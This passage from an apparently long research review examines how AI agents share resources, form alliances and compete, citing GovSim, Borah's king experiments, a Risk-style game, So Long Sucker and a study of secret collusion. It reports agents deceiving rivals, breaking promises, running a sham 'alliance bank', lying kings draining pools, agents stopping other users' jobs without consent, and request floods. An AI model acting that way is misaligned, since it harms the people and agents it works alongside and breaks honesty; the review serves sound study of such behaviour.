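The possibility of later rounds more than doubled the share of students who chose to fight. Making that possible future longer raised the share only a little more, although the average gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked the risk, since the loser of a fight lost 30 points and got nothing afterwards. The order of the matches may also have mattered. When the chance of another round rose in steps, the share choosing to fight rose from 22 to 51 to 73 per cent. In a session that began with the highest chance, the share was 57 per cent when the chance of another round was 75 per cent, 59 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent, and 35 per cent when there was no later round.

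These students decided only once per match, so they could never build up trust or punish anyone. The experiment shows that many people will treat a fight as an investment when the payoffs favour it, but not that they would break off cooperation that was already working. McBride and Skaperdas took their three probabilities from a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, who found that a longer expected future increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. In his experiment, players who defected had to face the same partner again.

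A longer future can also encourage cooperation in a contest, provided that both rivals remain. *Indefinitely repeated contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2021) studied pairs who competed repeatedly for a prize. Cooperating meant spending little, because two players who spend equally have the same odds whether they spend a lot or nothing. Participants spent less when they could expect more rounds, although this difference shrank as they gained experience. They also spent less when the end was uncertain than when they played a fixed number of rounds of the same average length. This agrees with the theoretical argument that people cooperate less when they know when the interaction will end.

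In the first version of the study, *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*, Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018) tested 240 participants and found no reliable benefit from a longer or an uncertain horizon. For the published article, they collected new data from 50% more participants, with better procedures and clearer instructions. The new results replace the old ones, but an effect that depends on such improvements may not be very strong in less controlled settings.

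### Free spending and divided prizes

In the experiments so far, the contest either followed the cooperation or took place without it. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) alternated cooperation and contest in *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated collective action with a contest*. In every round, each student in a group of two or four first decided whether to join a common project or keep a safe 60 points. Those who joined were charged about 20 points and divided the proceeds. Each then spent some of the round's earnings on a contest that determined how the group would divide the proceeds of the next project. In one version of the two-player game, a student ended the first stage with 90 points if both joined and 40 if only that student did. Games lasted ten rounds on average, and 388 students took part.

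Some groups had to spend exactly 10 per cent of their earnings on the contest, while others could spend as much as they liked. In the first round of the two-player game just described, 79 per cent joined the project under the fixed rule and 68 per cent under free spending. Across all rounds and versions of the game, Rosokha and colleagues estimate that free spending lowered cooperation by 44 percentage points. The estimate falls to 31 points when they account for unequal shares and for how students had behaved in earlier games. In first rounds alone it is 20 to 22 points, so much of the drop developed after the first round. Students were less willing to join when the shares had become unequal and when their own share was small, so the contest in one round could reduce cooperation in the next.

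Both groups had a contest, so the experiment does not compare cooperation with and without one. The fixed rule mainly stopped students from outspending each other. Nothing in the game could run out, and a student who stayed away from the project took nothing from the others. The result may also depend on the link between the two activities. Rosokha and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Savikhin and Sheremeta, in which students took part in a contest and a public goods game at the same time. The contest did not affect their contributions to the public good.

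Rosokha and colleagues divided the proceeds in proportion to spending. Brookins and colleagues found less cooperation under this rule than when one winner took everything, though only in the longer treatments with more contests. The choice of rule should not matter to players who care only about average earnings. If two rivals each spend 30 points on a prize of 120, proportional division gives each 60 for certain, and a single-winner lottery gives each an even chance of 120, which also averages 60. The 2018 manuscript by Brookins and colleagues reviews earlier experiments, which had conflicting results on which rule leads to more spending.

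This result is consistent with the worked example, in which restraint was hardest to sustain when the larger holder took the whole prize. In that example, a player who was slightly ahead was certain to win, whereas Brookins and colleagues chose the winner by lottery, so a player who had spent more could still lose. Their comparison suggests that people do not become more aggressive merely because a prize is indivisible. It does not show what people do when a small lead guarantees a win, as when a manager adopts the faster of two programs.

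### What carries over to AI agents

Each experiment reproduces only part of the situation of agents that share a budget before a contest.

| Experiment | What the participants share | How the conflict ends |
|---|---|---|
| De Luca and colleagues | A pool that they can run down | An equal split, at a cost |
| Ke and colleagues | The effort against an opponent | One ally takes the prize, or both divide it |
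| McBride and Skaperdas | A prize that they can divide in every round | The winner takes all later prizes |
| Rosokha and colleagues | A project that needs several contributors | Contributors divide the proceeds by spending |
| Brookins and colleagues | Nothing except an interest in low spending | One winner, or division by spending |

The directions of these effects are more likely to carry over to AI agents than their sizes. Students usually changed their behaviour in the direction the payoffs favoured, but often by amounts the models did not predict. In the working paper by Ke and colleagues, two strangers fighting over a prize spent about 80 per cent of its value in the later rounds, where the model predicts 50 per cent. An AI agent that chooses actions by their expected results would face the same incentives, but there is no reason to expect it to overspend by the same amount.

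Part of the difference comes from social preferences, such as a wish to be fair or a taste for winning. Rosokha and colleagues asked students what they expected others to do and which choices they considered appropriate. Expected payoffs accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in cooperation that their model could explain, and students' personal standards accounted for 31 per cent. Differences between people can also have a larger effect than the incentive being studied. In De Luca and colleagues' experiment, science students chose the low rate in the first round about 20 percentage points less often than humanities students, a larger gap than the cheap split produced. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up some of these standards, but further training and instructions can strengthen or remove them. A result from students in York is therefore not a baseline for how willing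 an agent will be to hold back.

AI agents face different stakes from the students, who earned between about €14 and $32 on average, depending on the experiment. Within that range, larger prizes did not change the pattern much. When Ke and colleagues doubled the prize in their working paper, spending roughly doubled too. The more important difference is that the students spent their own money. A student who put 70 points into a contest lost those points whether or not they won. An agent instructed only to produce the faster program gains nothing from unspent credits, apart from those it needs for the final check. It could well spend more than the students did because it lacks their most basic reason to limit spending.

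The number of rounds also matters. The repeated games in these experiments lasted about two to ten rounds on average, while an agent might draw on a shared budget hundreds of times in an afternoon. Agents would then have many more chances to respond to each other and more time to benefit from restraint. But if they know that the manager will choose on Friday, their situation resembles the games with a fixed end, in which Brookins and colleagues found less cooperation.

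Experience is the hardest factor to carry over from people to AI agents. In De Luca and colleagues' experiment, the low rate became about 1 percentage point less common with each game, and in the last five games the splits clustered more closely around the round in which the model predicts them. Students had also played ten practice games before playing for money. An AI agent that starts each task without a memory of earlier ones cannot learn this way during use. But its training may have included thousands of similar tasks and rewarded either restraint or grabbing. Without knowing that history, we cannot tell whether the agent will behave more like a student in the first game or in the twentieth.

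## Do AI agents preserve a shared resource when no contest follows?

AI agents often run down a shared resource even when no contest follows. An experiment on contests therefore needs a comparison group without a contest. Otherwise, researchers may attribute over-use to the contest when it would have happened anyway. The experiments in this section have no later contest. In some, each agent sees what every other agent took, while in others it sees only how much of the resource is left.

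Agents can exhaust a shared resource because they don't foresee that it will run out. They can also foresee this but fail to divide the resource among themselves, even when a division would benefit each of them. Or they can foresee it, be able to hold back, and still take more. It matters which of these happens when no contest follows, because expecting a contest gives agents a reason to take more but doesn't change their ability to predict regrowth or divide the resource.

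### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later studies have reused. In its best-known version, five copies of one language model play fishers who share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month has the same steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once.
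2. The program announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it freely in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons.
4. If the stock has fallen below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Otherwise the next month begins, until 12 months have passed.

The five agents can together catch 50 tons from a full lake every month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. Each agent then gets 10 tons a month, or 120 over the whole game. If they divide the entire lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons and nothing afterwards. Even a selfish agent is better off if the lake survives, but it can't ensure this alone. A group can also destroy the stock before its first discussion, which comes after the first catch. GovSim has two other versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories that pollute a river.

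Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. GPT-4o kept the resource from running out for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, Qwen-110B in 20 per cent and GPT-4 in 6.7 per cent. Most of the weaker models exhausted the resource within the first two months. These models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

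A year later, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake in every run, while GPT-4o-mini and the other small models emptied it in a month or two. These perfect scores are consistent with the earlier 53 per cent, because models in the original study also did better with fish than with sheep or pollution.

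Newer models do not always succeed either. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model from 2026, in 50 games of each version without letting the agents talk. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the agents kept the resource alive for an average of about three of the 12 rounds (26.5 per cent). Survival averaged 46.5 per cent of the rounds for fishing and 11.7 per cent for pollution.

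Agents did far better in a similar game, also without discussion. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubled each round up to its original size. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and o3, preserved the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, failed in three of five runs. The successful models included GPT-4o-mini, whose agents had emptied the lake in the first month in Curvo and colleagues' study. Borah's agents could each take at most a quarter of a full pool, and they earned a share of whatever they left in it. Such differences in rules and instructions can determine whether a resource survives, so a success rate from one game is a poor baseline for a contest in another.

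### Failing to foresee depletion

Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their harvests. They tested this with sets of 150 questions about the game. Models that more often chose a sustainable amount when asked on their own also made the resource last longer, and how often they did so accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in how long it lasted. But a model that is better at such questions is probably better at negotiating too, so the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause.

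Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, and giving the current figure. Groups then survived four months longer on average. In the runs by Curvo and colleagues, adding the same sentence meant that GPT-4o-mini survived all twelve months instead of one, and two Llama 3 models survived twelve instead of two. The sentence does the calculation for the agents, so these results support the view that they had failed to do it themselves. But it also gives all five agents the same number to aim for, which may help them coordinate.

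A model may be able to manage a shared resource under one description and fail to do so under another. Curvo and colleagues kept the arithmetic of the fishing game but rewrote it so that the agents shared a house and had to remove trash before it made the place unlivable. Of the 11 models that played both games, three preserved the lake in every run, while eight kept the house livable in every run. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns with the trash, which they never did with the fish. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models learned this habit from human writing about household chores.

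*Draining the Energy Commons* measures over-use more precisely, by comparing what agents need with the most the stock can regrow. Four copies of a model act as households that produce some of their own electricity and share a reserve. Each is told to keep its own supply going for as long as the game lasts, and that heavy use of the reserve can reduce later capacity for everyone. The agents cannot communicate or see what the others took.

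The reserve regrows by rS(1 − S/K) per round, where S is the current stock, K the capacity and r the rate of regrowth. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full and peaks at rK/4 when it is half full. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours at night and has a surplus of 7.25 during the day, so the four together need 11 from the reserve per round. With a capacity of 60 and r at 0.611, regrowth peaks at 9.17 kilowatt-hours, so demand is 1.2 times the peak.

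| Demand as a multiple of peak regrowth | Peak regrowth (kWh per round) | Average shortfall below the half-full level, by model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 to 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 13 to 36% |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 39 to 58% |

The agents left the reserve almost untouched when regrowth could cover their needs, so they did not drain it out of habit. But when their needs were 1.2 times peak regrowth, 29 of 30 groups effectively emptied it within the 24 rounds. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini agents requested on average only 4 per cent more than peak regrowth in the first 12 rounds, yet all ten ran out. Once the reserve is less than half full, every further draw also reduces the next round's regrowth, so the decline accelerates.

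Sustainable use was still feasible. The four households had to close a gap of about 1.8 kilowatt-hours per round, less than half a kilowatt-hour each, and they could switch off some of their demand. The study also computed that a single planner deciding for all four under the same rules, with a discount factor δ of 0.95, would never let the reserve end a round below half full. Self-interested users who gave the same weight to the future also preserved the reserve, but with δ at 0.90 they depleted it about as badly as the language models did.

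Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the depletion, though self-interest combined with impatience would. According to the study, these values should not be treated as a measure of how the models reason internally. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same decline, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

### Failing to coordinate

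*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives clearer evidence of a coordination failure, because the agents knew what was available and each would have done better by acting differently. Each agent had one job and chose between server A, which could process six jobs per round, and server B, which could process two. In one test, nine agents had a single round left before their deadline, and all had seen proof that A was working. With the clearest instructions about A, every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent in all 24 groups chose A. In each group, six jobs succeeded and three failed, although the two servers together could have processed eight.

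Too many agents chose A because they all received the same information and responded to it in the same way. Greed can't explain this, since each agent had a 67 per cent chance at A and would have been certain to finish if it alone had switched to B. Nor did the agents lack information about A. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left capacity unused. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, requests spread across both servers when the researchers gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for.

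Anthropic found a more extreme pile-up in August 2026, when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes this to similar agents tending to make the same decision in the same situation.

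That may be only part of the explanation. In the experiment with two servers, an agent could benefit from leaving the crowded one, but in a crowded queue, an agent that asks less often probably loses its place. If so, the flood of requests was also a social dilemma. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but it does not report testing one for this problem.

Communication reduces over-use in GovSim. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions from groups of the four best models, over-use rose by 22 per cent. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount.

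Agents can also coordinate without talking if they all work out the same division. Yuan and colleagues told each agent to consider whether the group was using the same resource and whether one agent's use left less for the others, and then to take the share that matched its label, from A0 to A4. Average survival rose from 26.5 to 85.2 per cent of the game. Asking agents to predict and respond to what the others would do helped much less, and the simplest version of this method averaged 32.2 per cent. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. When agents were not asked whether they were using the same resource, they divided the whole pool instead of the part that could regrow, and survival fell to 58.1 per cent.

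The most realistic tests give each agent its own user. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone, which they call a coordinator. They did this in four simulated settings:

- Researchers share an overnight budget for language-model use that is too small for all their jobs. In one case, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that models process, and the budget was 100 million.
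- Programmers want their changes tested and merged into shared code before a release deadline, but there is not enough testing time for all of them.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so the agents have to move routine patients and find them new times.
- Friends share a food order or a holiday booking, and one of them has a special request.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The agents in these teams could send each other messages or leave comments.

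| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user | What helped the teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Value of completed jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A team lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Code release | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | A known order of priority and a decision to drop the last change |
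| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | Firm instructions to book a same-day visit |
| Group order or booking | Special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | | A block on checkout until the agent had read its messages |

Teams that could not send messages did even worse with the research budget, reaching 7 and 2 per cent of the best result. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about patients, silent teams did at least as well as talking teams for four of the five models.

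A group can waste a resource without taking too much of it, as happened with the research budget. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Teams also did worse when they spent more on jobs they never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think nobody took responsibility for setting priorities. When a lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, although each user still had a separate agent.

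A coordinator knows what every user needs and does not have to persuade anyone. The clinic experiment helps separate these two advantages. When each patient's information arrived in several separate calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the coordinator 93 per cent. When it arrived in one call, the teams succeeded 93 per cent of the time and the coordinator 97 per cent, so most of that model's problem was scattered information. Opus 5 teams trailed the coordinator by about 12 percentage points even when all the information came at once. Their agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient. Firmer instructions raised these teams' success rate from 71 to 95 per cent across all cases.

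Group orders went wrong mostly because the special request arrived too late. Someone had sent it to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but that agent had received it before checkout in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without any change. Letting only a team lead check out made almost no difference, although having a lead had helped a great deal with the research budget.

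### Choosing to take more

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share a resource for three months, then added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 units to 35. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

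Borah's study is more revealing because nobody told the agents to be selfish. In the basic game, an agent earns one point for every 3 dollars it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar the group leaves in the pool. An agent that takes 3 more dollars therefore gains a net 0.25 points, while each of the other three agents loses 0.75. This makes a single round a social dilemma, but over 12 rounds the agents do much better if the pool survives.

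Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same 30-dollar limit as everyone else. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a third version, the king first tells the others how much is in the pool and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
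|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell had only five runs, but many of the drops are too large to dismiss as chance. They are also hard to explain as sensible self-interest. If the other three agents take 15 dollars each, 75 dollars remain. A king that takes all of it gets 25 points and ends the game, while a king that takes 15 gets 20 points every round, or 240 over the game. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 per cent of what remained, and the pool collapsed almost at once. All four agents together earned 42 points on average, compared with 1,032 in the game without a king.

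These models could do the necessary calculations. When Borah asked them separate questions about the game, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time. All six models got at least 92 per cent right when choosing between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. o4-mini recognised every false announcement by a king, yet its pools collapsed in all the games with lying kings. These results rule out ignorance of the rules better than GovSim's do. But a test question prompts the model to consider the long term, while in the game it has to do so unprompted. Some of these agents may therefore have overused the pool because they failed to apply what they could work out, and not because they valued a larger share above preserving it.

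The agents' written reasoning gives some support to the idea that they took more on purpose. Human readers classified samples of it as concerned with the group or with the agent's own gain. For GPT-4o, 90 per cent of the samples from ordinary kings showed concern for the group, but only 50 per cent of those from kings who could lie. For GPT-5, every sample from kings who could lie was about the agent's own gain. The readers classified only ten samples per model and role in each game, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

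In the runs Borah examined where the pool survived, the kings took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. Agents knew how many rounds remained, so backward induction predicts a grab at the end.

Taking from others does not always harm the group. When agents shared a research budget in *Worse Together*, those built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same case, perhaps because some of the stopped jobs were less valuable. Counting hostile acts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what happens to the resource.

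Changing only how agents regard each other can also change how much they take. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's rules the same and told agents whether they liked each other, trusted each other or were open to each other's proposals. They tested each of these three relations on four models, in groups of three agents. Agents on good terms managed the resource clearly better than agents on bad terms in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Compared with telling agents nothing about their relations, however, good relations helped some models and harmed others.

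The agents faced the same arithmetic whether they were on good or bad terms, so their ability to predict regrowth is unlikely to explain the difference. Bad relations may have made them less willing to hold back, less able to reach an agreement, or both. This matters for experiments on contests because announcing a later contest also tells the agents that they are rivals. If they then take more, part of the effect may come from being told they are rivals rather than from the prize. Adding a group of agents who learn that they are rivals but have nothing to win could test this.

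## How do AI agents behave when they need allies but only one can win?

Rivals that care only about winning can still gain by helping each other if the loss falls on a third player, as in the earlier example with agents A, B and C. But each ally is tempted to accept help without returning it, and since only one agent can win, both know the alliance has to end.

In all the main experiments below, rivals can form alliances, and most have a single winner. Players can usually remember earlier moves in the same game but start the next game without a reputation. Only one of these experiments includes a shared resource.

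### Why rivals hesitate to help each other

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) defined an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma between two players in a larger zero-sum game, given what the other players are doing. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always a loss for the others.

One of their examples is Gifting, a game in which three players start with five chips each. On every turn, a player must give one of its own chips to someone else or discard it. Once all players have used up their own chips, whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for the lead share it. The table shows what players A and B get if player C discards all its own chips, with A's share first.

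| | B gives its chips to A | B discards its chips |
|---|---|---|
| A gives its chips to B | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| A discards its chips | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If A and B swap all their chips, they share the prize and C gets nothing. If nobody gives anything, all three tie at zero chips and get a third each. But A and B each do better by discarding their chips, whatever the other does. Swapping one chip at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the player who receives the first chip is ahead and can win alone by giving nothing back.

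If the three played this game repeatedly, A and B could threaten to stop giving after a betrayal. By the grim trigger formula, the threat works if δ, the chance of another game, is at least (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.75. That is a high probability to require of agents that may never meet again.

Hughes and colleagues also include cases in which two players fail to ally only because each fears the other won't cooperate. In their Matching game, each of three players chooses one of two options, say red or blue. A player who chooses differently from the other two gets nothing, and the others split the prize. If all three choose the same option, each gets a third. Suppose C always chooses red. If A and B both choose blue, they get half each, and neither can gain by betraying the other. But if only one of them chooses blue, that player gets nothing, while choosing red guarantees at least a third.

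Alliance dilemmas are common, at least in very simple games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two options per player. In 54 per cent of them, the third player could behave in a way that created such a dilemma for the other two.

They then trained small neural networks to play Gifting by trial and error. Three networks learning together soon stopped giving chips and settled for the three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that reciprocated by copying another's choices, the copied network learned to give, and the two shared the prize. Without such a partner, the networks formed alliances only after the researchers added contracts that the game enforced.

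This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the networks learned from scratch and had no language. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about alliances and can propose one in their first message. But they face the same payoffs, so they still need a reason to believe each other.

### A war game with deals that nothing enforces

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) tests language models in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control a particular pair of diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so a rival wants either the same pair or the other one. Players don't know which, and they see only the territories they hold or border.

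On each turn, a player adds two troops to its own territory, plus two more for every region it fully controls. It can attack its neighbours and hold one private conversation of up to eight messages. It can also place up to two support troops on a rival's territory. Players cannot use support troops for themselves or save them, so a player loses nothing at the time by giving them away, but doing so strengthens a rival who may attack later. The players can agree on anything, and only the other players' reactions deter them from breaking a deal.

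O'Neill and colleagues used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and ran 1,136 games with almost 17,000 negotiations. In one part of the study, they gave one agent per game an extra instruction or barred it from negotiating, then compared its results with an ordinary agent's in the same 162 starting positions. The p-value is the chance of a difference in wins at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.

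| Change to one agent | Games won | p-value | Negotiations in which it deceived | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 | | |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Ask for better terms | 30.9% | 0.024 | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for support troops | 30.9% | 0.041 | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 | 83.0% | 62.2% |

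An agent that could not negotiate won 20 games instead of 36. Its three rivals could still make deals with one another, so this result shows how much it hurts a player to be the only one without allies. It does not show that negotiation helps everyone, which is impossible because each game has only one winner.

O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that agents need the freedom to change allies. The evidence is weaker here, since the agent with one partner won only nine fewer games than the ordinary agent, which could be chance. The agent with one partner also deceived less and kept more of its promises, and the researchers suggest that dealing repeatedly with the same partner makes agents more reliable. But this agent was told to return to its partner every turn, whatever happened, so it may just have been following an order to be loyal.

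Deception helped agents win, but apparently no more than hard bargaining did. The agent told to deceive won 53 games, and the agents that asked for better terms or more troops won 50 each. Deception became four times as common, while the share of promises kept fell by only about 8 percentage points. The agent seems to have misled others more often about its reasons and plans than by breaking specific agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern without being told to deceive. In a separate set of games, it deceived in 31 per cent of its negotiations and kept 78 per cent of its promises, both higher than the average for the six models.

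To measure deception, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read the agents' conversations together with the private reasons they had written down. The rules encouraged scheming by stating that only one player could win and by calling the command for starting a conversation "collude". O'Neill and colleagues note that an apparently harmless game can lead models to deceive in ways they would refuse if asked directly. The same models might well be more honest in a workplace, where nobody has told them that bluffing is part of the game.

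### Are people less reliable allies?

O'Neill and colleagues also had 40 students and staff play 82 games, each against three AI agents. The people won 41.5 per cent of these games. From the same starting positions, the average AI agent won 22.0 per cent against other AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent. People promised support troops about 6 times per 100 deals, compared with 38 for the average agent, but they received slightly more such promises.

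The results only partly support the abstract's claim that people are significantly less reliable partners than the AI agents. People kept 65.4 per cent of their promises and the average agent kept 70.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7 per cent, was statistically significant. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often people's negotiations ended in a deal, with 83.5 per cent in the main results and 73.5 per cent in the introduction and a detailed table. Both are below the agents' 94 per cent, so people walked away without a deal more often, but it is unclear how much more.

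Models also vary around the average. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked promises in the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate freely before they all move at once. Each tested model played France in eight games, and other language models identified its promises and checked them against its moves. Kimi K2 broke the largest share of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest, with no clear link to model size. The most commonly broken promises were those to support another player or join an attack.

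### So Long Sucker

In *Cooperate to Compete*, an agent can sometimes win without allies. Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed the board game So Long Sucker in 1950 so that players need allies and eventually have to abandon them. In the original version, four players each start with seven chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player adds a chip to a pile or starts a new pile, then usually chooses who moves next. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the owner of that colour captures the pile, removes at least one chip from the game and keeps the rest. A player who has to move but has no chips is out, unless somebody donates one. The last player left wins.

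*So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) gives an example of why players need each other. Red wants to capture a pile, but it is Yellow's turn, and Yellow is running out of chips. Red proposes that Yellow play a blue chip on an empty space and give Red the next turn. In return, Red promises to hand over the yellow chip from the captured pile. Red cannot make the capture without Yellow's help, but Yellow has to help first, and nothing forces Red to keep the promise.

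Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained neural networks to play a version of the game without negotiation. The networks reached about half the maximum reward, but the reward was mainly for legal and quick moves, so we can learn little about alliances from the result.

In January 2026, one researcher had four language models play 146 games against one another. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives the percentage of games each model won. Short games began with three chips per player and lasted about 17 turns, and long games began with seven chips and lasted about 54. Players could not send messages in the silent games.

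| Model | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3 | 34.9 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4 | 32.6 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original write-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, emphasises that Gemini's win rate rose from 9 per cent in short games to 90 per cent in long ones, while GPT-OSS's fell from 67 to 10 per cent. It concludes that deception works better as tasks become more complex. But in this comparison, players could talk only in the long games. In games with talking, Gemini was already slightly ahead in short games, so there was no reversal.

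In silent games, Gemini's win rate rose from 9 per cent in shorter games to 70 per cent in longer ones. Players could not send messages in these games, so Gemini cannot have won them by persuading its rivals. Longer games may have favoured the model that planned better. Talking raised Gemini's win rate in long games to 90 per cent, but all the percentages for long games are multiples of ten. If there were only ten games of each kind, the increase is two wins.

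The transcripts contain clear cases of manipulation. Gemini offered to look after its allies' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then declared the bank closed. When four copies of Gemini played each other in 16 further games, the bank never appeared, and the players talked about taking fair turns instead. According to the write-up, Gemini cooperates when it expects others to do the same and exploits weaker opponents. That is possible, but copies of one model also tend to make similar proposals and may find it easier to agree. The win rates of about 25 per cent do not show which explanation is right, because four identical players would win equally often however they treated each other.

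The researcher then opened the game to the public. In the follow-up, which has the same main title, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, people won 535 of 605 completed games (88.4 per cent) against three AI players. The follow-up concludes that deception by AI works on other AI systems but not yet on people. Another of its findings suggests a simpler explanation, that people could let the AI players weaken each other without having to see through any lies. When AI players captured a pile, they targeted other AI players 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected from random choices, since two of their three opponents were AI players.

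People completed only about a tenth of the 6,047 sessions they started. They abandoned about 2,900 after at least one turn, and had already been eliminated in only 20 of those. The follow-up takes this as evidence that losing was not why people quit, but a player in a bad position can leave before being eliminated. People also did far better in the follow-up than in *Cooperate to Compete*, where they won about as often as the strongest model. The two studies used different games and different models, so neither figure measures how people compare with AI agents in general.

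The write-ups also give inconsistent game counts. The original gives both 146 and 162, and the 16 games between copies of Gemini account for the difference. The follow-up gives a total of 698, although 146 and 605 add up to 751. Because there are so few long games and the counts are inconsistent, the project is better as a source of examples than of reliable rates.

### A partner the others don't know about

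Players can form a secret alliance at the expense of other people or agents, as sellers do when they secretly fix prices. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would choose to do this. In four-player games, they offered one agent either a private message channel or private strategic hints, which it could share with a partner of its choice. In the basic version, the offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. Both the agent and its chosen partner could refuse without penalty.

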